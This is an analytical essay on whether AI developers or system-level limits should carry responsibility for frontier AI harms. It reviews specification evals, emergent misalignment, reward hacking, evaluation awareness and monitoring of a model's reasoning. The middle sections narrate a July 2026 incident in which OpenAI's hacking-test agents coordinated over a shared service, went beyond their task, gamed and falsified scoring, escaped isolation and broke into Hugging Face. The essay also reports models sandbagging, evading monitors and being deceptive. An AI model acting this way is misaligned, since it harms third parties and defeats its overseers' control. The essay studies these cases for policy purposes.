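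In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI tested six of its own models on 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer from 1 to 7, including its own, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, while two later models scored 84% and 87%. OpenAI's influence over its models seems to have grown, but these were everyday conversations with no attempts to trick the models, and the tests left out agents. The scores also give every prompt equal weight, so a chatbot that writes three haiku when it is allowed only one is marked down as much as one that fails on a dangerous request.

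*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes an audit by outside researchers, who divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's equivalent into 197, then put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. In preliminary results, Claude Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's statements about 15% of the time and the later Sonnet 4.6 about 2%. Sonnet 4 had not received the special training on the constitution, so the difference suggests that this training works, although Sonnet 4.6 also differed in other ways.

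GPT-4o did worse in a November 2026 study than in OpenAI's test, where it complied 72% of the time. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure. They report that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that OpenAI's specification places on it, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of Anthropic's. The two GPT-4o results can both be right, because OpenAI's test covered ordinary requests of every kind and this study covered strict rules under pressure. The scores also depended on which AI model graded the answers. When different models graded the same answers, one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the models stayed the same.

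Rhodes and Singer also compared how well models followed their own maker's specification and a competitor's. After adjusting for the difficulty of each document, they found no clear advantage for a company's own models. Much of what looks like obedience to a specification may therefore be general good behaviour that any careful developer would train. Anthropic's internal test is designed to distinguish the two. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, an AI investigator invents situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. A competent but unremarkable answer scores 0 on a scale from −3 to +3.

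The same researchers searched laws and official guidance for rules that an AI system could obey or break in a single response. About 68% of the rules in the companies' specifications qualified, compared with 25% of those in financial conduct regulations. The laws mostly regulate what firms do, and even a law about what a chatbot must disclose may be written as a duty on the company that designs it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model behaves well may therefore find more to test in its maker's specification, which the maker can rewrite, than in the law.

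A developer's influence also depends on the kind of training it uses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training a model on prompts much like those in a blackmail test made it blackmail people less in that test, but did not improve its behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, improved behaviour more widely.

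### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers can change a model's behavior without being able to predict how, and this can be dangerous, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in their 2025 paper "Emergent Misalignment". They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. When the researchers then asked about other subjects, the model behaved in ways that had not been in the fine-tuning data. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

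The figure usually given for the effect is about 20% misaligned answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this comes from eight questions the original researchers selected afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still alarming for a model that had been further trained only to write bad code.

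Comparison models helped the researchers narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that training on insecure code did not have it either when the user had requested the code for a harmless educational purpose. The model was apparently learning from the circumstances in which the assistant wrote the code as well as from the code itself.

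This is easier to understand given that fine-tuning on examples usually lowers the same loss as pretraining, and nothing in that loss confines the change to programming. A model could lower the loss by learning a habit that applies only to code, or by shifting towards a character who would harm the people it works for. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites experiments in which the broad change was easier for a model to learn, and others that traced the effect to patterns in the network that correspond to a persona. Someone who writes insecure code for a class has no such malice, which may be why the educational version looked harmless.

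Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 models with public weights. Only two became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The version of one model trained on secure code responded to an unfinished sentence about being betrayed by saying it would end the friendship. The version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

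They also found that models usually learned the programming task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misaligned models, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the programming skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, a developer has to know what to look for before it can stop in time, and the largest models were the most susceptible.

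Researchers are starting to predict emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers can learn more from such predictions about known failures than about undiscovered ones.

### Permission to cheat

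Betley and colleagues deliberately taught their model something bad. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, which can develop without anyone intending it. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating, and gave the models hints about how to cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training.

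The Anthropic researchers then changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misalignment. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. It may work because a model that has permission to cheat learns only how to pass the tests, without also learning to be the kind of system that breaks rules, as it might if it cheated against its instructions.

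Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that the model had a reason to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then checked, among other things, whether the models would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or invent evidence against a colleague. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure where higher is worse. Models whose training instructions had permitted cheating scored close to those that had never cheated.

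In their main experiment, Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could get the same protection earlier by changing what the model believed. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to praise reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had read no such documents. A model can evidently endorse a principle in conversation without that principle governing what it learns next. Jose and Stastny tested one model, and they note that companies probably train on their specifications at a much larger scale, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's constitution fails in this way.

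The reframing may also have hidden some of the damage. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in other settings and found that models behaved well on ordinary questions but badly when a question resembled the training instructions. This could happen even if the question meant the opposite of those instructions. They found the same pattern when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 25% of the time when told to format its answers like code. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not remove the problem either. A group at the UK's AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tried.

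Supporters of the builder-responsibility view can point out that, in these experiments, a person wrote the training instructions and a different sentence would have prevented much of the harm. In Hilbert's terms, that sentence is a reasonable alternative design, and a court could ask why the developer had not used it. Supporters of the system-limits view can reply that few people would have guessed that permitting a model to cheat would make it safer, and that the fix left faults a standard test would miss.

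The builders' choices mattered, but choosing well depended on knowledge that nobody had before the experiments. That excuse weakens with time. In 2024, a developer that ignored reward hacking could say that no one had shown it could spread into sabotage, but developers can no longer say that. The next surprise of this kind will still come without a published warning, and if it comes in a system able to do catastrophic damage, developers will learn about the problem too late to protect that system's victims.

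### Tests that the model recognises

A developer that can't predict a model's behaviour can try to test for it. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times and sees no dangerous action. If the agent had a 0.3% chance of acting dangerously each time, the chance of seeing nothing would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But an agent with a rate of 0.3% would still act dangerously about 3,000 times in a million tasks. To be confident that failures are very rare, a company needs to run many more tests under conditions that resemble real use.

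Models can recognise when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or concealing what they had done. Afterwards the models took such actions much less often, but they also remarked more often that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made the models behave better, and could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A company in this position can't tell how far its training has made a model honest and how far it has taught the model to recognise tests.

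The problem now affects routine safety work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often detect when they are being evaluated, and have built a standard measure of how easily models recognise each test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. This left the developer without an independent opinion on that question.

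If a model misbehaves even though it suspects that people are watching, the developer still learns of a fault. The UK's AI Security Institute found one in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated security exercises, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes went ahead after reasoning that the action was outside its permitted scope. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and said that Astra may have behaved differently because it knew the targets were simulated. A model that treats a simulation as harmless might be more careful with a real network, but a developer can't safely assume that it would be.

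### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this text, called a *chain of thought*, for signs of a bad plan. It may also reveal that a model is behaving well only because it has detected signs of a test. However, the text is an incomplete record of what the network computes, so it may omit such evidence.

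OpenAI reported on 3 September 2026 that this kind of monitoring had become less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. It stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model is able to do more than what it is inclined to do.

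Few outsiders could have discovered this, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But OpenAI also says in the same document that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI should say only that Astra does better on the evaluations. That description is safer, especially since the British institute found Astra more likely than Sol to go beyond its authorised targets.

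OpenAI knew the value of the readable reasoning it was losing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* recalls that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called such reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Such a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's lower score, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead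 work on an industry-wide standard.

How easily people can monitor a model depends partly on what its developer builds. A company may give up some ability to inspect its model for better performance, and competitors may feel they have to follow. Those who want to hold developers responsible can argue that the company should answer for that choice. A regulator could also restrict such choices before training starts, without knowing what the model would later do.

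### Repairing known faults

Researchers are better at correcting a fault once they have found it and can measure it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to repair other models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, reward hacking and power-seeking. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. They kept trying for up to 48 hours.

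The score measured the fraction of the remaining problem that a method removed. If a model scored *b* out of 1 on a test before training and *s* afterwards, that fraction was (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would remove half of the problem. The researchers combined several tests for each failure by taking a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes a root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

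For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced human researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents found better methods for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The improvements were also partial. In the runs Chen and colleagues used to check which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap for flattery.

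Developers may have to rely on AI systems to correct more capable models, so Chen and colleagues also tried an early version of this arrangement. They gave the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the unfinished model's score on a simulated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models were close in ability, so the result is little evidence of whether a weak system could correct a much stronger one.

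The agents could make progress only because the failures were "well-characterized," the term used in the title, meaning that people had already identified each one and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that unknown or rare failures would give such agents nothing to work on, and that they did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training. Emergent misalignment had no test before 2025, and the standard test would have missed the faults that Dubiński and colleagues uncovered. The agents also needed supervision, since the researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by luck, but some tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating.

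OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October, six weeks after Astra's safety overview, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the new model more deceptive than its predecessor and that it did not always describe its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

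The fault seems to have been connected with OpenAI's effort to reduce "model laziness", in which an agent stops before it has finished a task. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent, but it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to balance an agent's persistence against its respect for limits. A developer that rewards an agent for overcoming obstacles also has to teach it not to work around missing permissions.

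The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The case supports the claim that companies can find faults in their own systems and act on them, but it also shows how little control they may have over what training produces. OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within its instructions, trained one that did so less reliably than the last, and announced the cancellation before it had found out why. Withholding the model protected its intended users but could not have protected anyone from an accident during training or testing, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

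### What each view needs

The case for holding developers responsible depends most on their influence over their models. Developers choose the data, the rewards and even the sentence that tells a model whether cheating is allowed, and the experiments show that these choices can change its behaviour a great deal. Blaming a developer also requires that it could have predicted at least the kind of harm that might follow. A claimant who alleges negligence will look for a test that would have revealed the fault or a repair that would have removed it. Strict liability requires none of this, but it makes a company safer only if the company can reduce the danger, either by verifying and correcting its models or by not building them.

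Supporters of the system-limits view argue that developers are poor at predicting what their models will do, and fear that correction will come too late when a harm is irreversible. They differ in how much they need verification. Required tests, licences and red lines work only if somebody can find out what a model would do. A model that recognises tests or reveals less of its reasoning therefore weakens these rules, though it also strengthens the case for having rules. A limit on the size of a training run needs none of the four abilities, because a developer complies by not training a model above the limit.

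## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and similar incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise for nine days. Two reports published on 26 August describe what happened. OpenAI wrote one about its own failures. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked for METR and the research group Redwood Research, wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

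### What the agents were trying to do

From 7 July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems, to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof that it had got in. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from hacking, because they would have masked the models' abilities. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

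Many of the tasks were impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to score. Some explored a shared service that supplied software packages, noticed traces of other agents there, and began leaving messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

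Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had set up no such check, but much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to evade the one they expected.

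Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were trying to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% seemed to be looking mainly for information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the two motives were often hard to separate. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result, and neither report found that they intended to damage Hugging Face.

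On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from one process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, over 90% soon joined in.

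Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

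The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The claim at the congressional panel that the company repelled the attack therefore probably overstates how much its defences did.

### Training or evaluation?

According to both reports, the break-in happened during evaluation runs, though some accounts place it during training. Evaluation runs measure a model's abilities and are not meant to change its weights, so the agents were unlike Matthias's lift, which keeps learning while in use.

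The habits behind the attack came from training. On 8 May an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file, and others began to answer. By 26 May agents had reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. The model that later led the attack was training during this period.

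OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents probed systems outside their tasks more and more often, and the most serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply. Researchers had deliberately induced this kind of reward hacking in laboratory experiments, but OpenAI discovered much of it in its own training only after an attack on another company.

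### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Decided that they did not need to stop the test |
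| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service, which had crashed | Replaced the service and tightened access, then restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | Stopped the tests and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

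OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July. By 23 July staff reported they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, and on 25 July they stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

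On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run allegedly escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in, according to a lawsuit described by IBTimes UK. OpenAI's August plan had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. If the allegation is true, detection had improved greatly since July, but the response was still slower than the plan required. OpenAI then paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to the September escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

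### Whose decisions they were

Hilbert would assign responsibility to whoever made the decisions at each stage of a system's life, and in this case OpenAI made nearly all of them. It set the objective, trained the model for persistence and teamwork, and rewarded some of the cheating. No customer had misused the product. OpenAI also filled the usual roles of deployer and user, choosing the tasks, the isolation, the shared package service and the time each agent had.

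The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, and were told that any other route would fail. This reflects better on OpenAI than Hilbert's account, in which the system's sole aim was to score well. But the instruction was framed in terms of the score, and many agents responded by looking for ways to disguise the route they had taken.

OpenAI could have taken several precautions, such as removing tasks that no model had ever solved or keeping the agents from sharing a service through which they could communicate. After the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in a commercial product could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. OpenAI could object that such instructions would also have changed what the original test was measuring.

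OpenAI could not say the same about monitoring, because reading an agent's reasoning does not change how it performs, and the company already monitored some of its internal programming agents this way. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. Monitoring is the clearest case of what Hilbert calls a reasonable alternative design.

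Flaws in the package service and in Hugging Face's own software also contributed to the break-in, as did credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed. A court could take these mistakes into account, but they would probably not reduce OpenAI's share of the responsibility by much, because the people who made them had not decided to run hacking agents.

The attack became easier to foresee between May and July. In early May OpenAI could say it had not expected agents in separate runs to pass each other notes. By 5 July its staff knew that agents in this same evaluation had taken control of part of OpenAI's network, and the company restarted the hacking tests two days later. From then on, a break-in outside the test was a foreseeable kind of harm.

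### What nobody chose

Nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target or told agents with separate tasks to work together. No one designed the organisation that developed on the message board. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Agents agreed on ways to veto one another's plans, and some began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results might help the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified actions, mostly as small tests of how to fool the scorer.

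OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. This is a weak excuse for the company, because other staff had seen the board in May and June, and a court could treat their knowledge as the company's. It is a better excuse for failing to predict that hundreds of agents would organise an attack, because nobody seems to have seen anything like that before.

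Supporters of holding builders responsible can cite much of this record. Even where the agents' behaviour was new, a person could have stopped it. On 27 June someone with the authority to end the test looked at the evidence and let the test continue. A company that expected to pay for every break-in might have given that person different instructions.

Supporters of the system-limits view can cite the same events. OpenAI, a wealthy company with a large safety staff, believed its test environment was secure and learned of its mistake from the victim. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release check would not have covered it. A rule that hacking agents may run only on machines with no route to the internet would have applied before the break-in.

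### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's description suggests that people simply set up the tests wrongly. If so, fault is easier to assign than at OpenAI, where agents also had to defeat working controls. Meta has said that its systems got into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, citing an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute.

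The Hugging Face break-in was one of many cases in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation during testing. California says the company had made 27 of these losses of control public by mid-November but told state investigators of more than 80. Most may have been minor. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the complaint describes access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If OpenAI knew of such intrusions at the time, the company would find it harder to call the July attack a surprise.

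### Who has had to answer

Fifteen states made the first official demands in August, when they asked OpenAI for an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the model. The error matters because a law triggered by release would not have covered it. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September and held his hearing at the end of the month. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the agency's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the break-in can't have been its original cause.

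A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking anyone again. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California followed on 16 November, after subpoenaing OpenAI in October. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. The evidence supports the claim that some kind of break-in was foreseeable, but it is weaker for an attack by 700 cooperating agents. California accuses the company of misleading the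 public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both claims concern what OpenAI did and said, so the state doesn't have to prove that the agents intended anything.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. This is partly fair, since Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. But a company has less reason to be surprised by a danger that the whole industry knows about.

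The penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR and Redwood investigators used in six days. A court could count many more violations, particularly if it found that OpenAI had misled consumers. California also wants the company to give up any profits it made through misconduct. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost it more than the fines. No court is known to have ruled on either suit, and no regulator is known to have fined OpenAI over the break-in.

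### From contained incidents to catastrophe

One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The incident shows that some of the steps leading to a catastrophe can happen. Agents pursued a goal their developer had not set, cooperated on a large scale, broke into a well-defended company and went unnoticed by their makers for days. They usually carried on even when they recognised that they were doing wrong.

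Other steps toward a catastrophe were missing. The agents were trying to pass a test and seldom tried to deceive people, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. It's uncertain how reassuring that is, because the shutdown depended on somebody noticing. On 19 July, agents in a later test gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure before its staff intervened.

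The absence of a catastrophe in 80 incidents is not very reassuring either. As with clean test runs, it suggests only that the risk per incident was below about 4%. Even that limit assumes that the incidents were alike and independent, and that future agents will be no more capable.

A better estimate would require knowing what the same agents would have done if a more harmful route to a high score had been available. OpenAI excluded that question from the investigation, as well as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's remedies will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for independent inquiries into all three questions, and that these could take weeks or months. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI had locked it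 away as part of the containment.

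## Whether the threat of paying damages can prevent a catastrophe

The penalties California wants from OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in are too small to change how the company behaves. Supporters of the builder-responsibility view have larger sums in mind, and argue that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. This is plausible for harm the company can pay for, such as flooding a neighbour's field, but less so for harm that exceeds what it could ever pay.

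In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before it. He asked whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that governments should directly regulate major hazards to health and the environment, and that liability is appropriate for most ordinary accidents.

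### Who knows, who can sue, and what it costs

A factory's engineers usually know its machines better than an inspector does, so the inspector will sometimes misjudge which precautions are worth their cost. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that strict liability avoids this problem, because the court only has to measure the harm and the company decides which precautions to take.

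AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, which seems to be a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But the threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from learning more, as Reed and colleagues warned about monitoring. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar temptation to avoid safety tests. If a company's own test had revealed the danger, a jury might award punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. Strict liability only partly solves this, because proof of bad conduct can still increase the damages.

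Makers of drugs and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Developers do sometimes resist the temptation. OpenAI, for example, published the finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, even though a plaintiff could one day quote it in court.

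A victim can sue only if she knows who harmed her, and people who breathe in a carcinogen they can't see or smell may never find out. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that many AI harms will be easier to trace than the effects of greenhouse gases, because specific people trained and deployed the system. Tracing is likely to be easier when an agent runs in its developer's data centre and leaves records there. Even so, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI recognised the stolen credentials in its own files. If a terrorist used a model with public weights to design a virus, the developer would have no record of the conversation, and investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

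When accidents are rare, liability is cheaper than regulation, because lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies need inspecting and the possible harm is so large. If there were a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, an agency that cost $1 billion would pay for itself by reducing that chance to 0.99%.

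### What a company with limited assets will buy

The most serious weakness of liability as a protection against catastrophe is that a company may be *judgment-proof*, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. Let *x* be the amount spent on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of a disaster given that spending, and *H* the harm from a disaster. Society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. A company that would have to pay for all the harm faces the same total, so it chooses the same precautions.

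Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, leaving a probability *p*(*x*) of a catastrophe that does harm *H*. If the company's assets *A* are smaller than *H*, it can't lose more than *A*, so it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. Society gains from more precautions until another dollar spent reduces the expected harm by only a dollar, which happens when −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. The company stops sooner, when another dollar reduces its own expected loss by only a dollar, which happens when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1.

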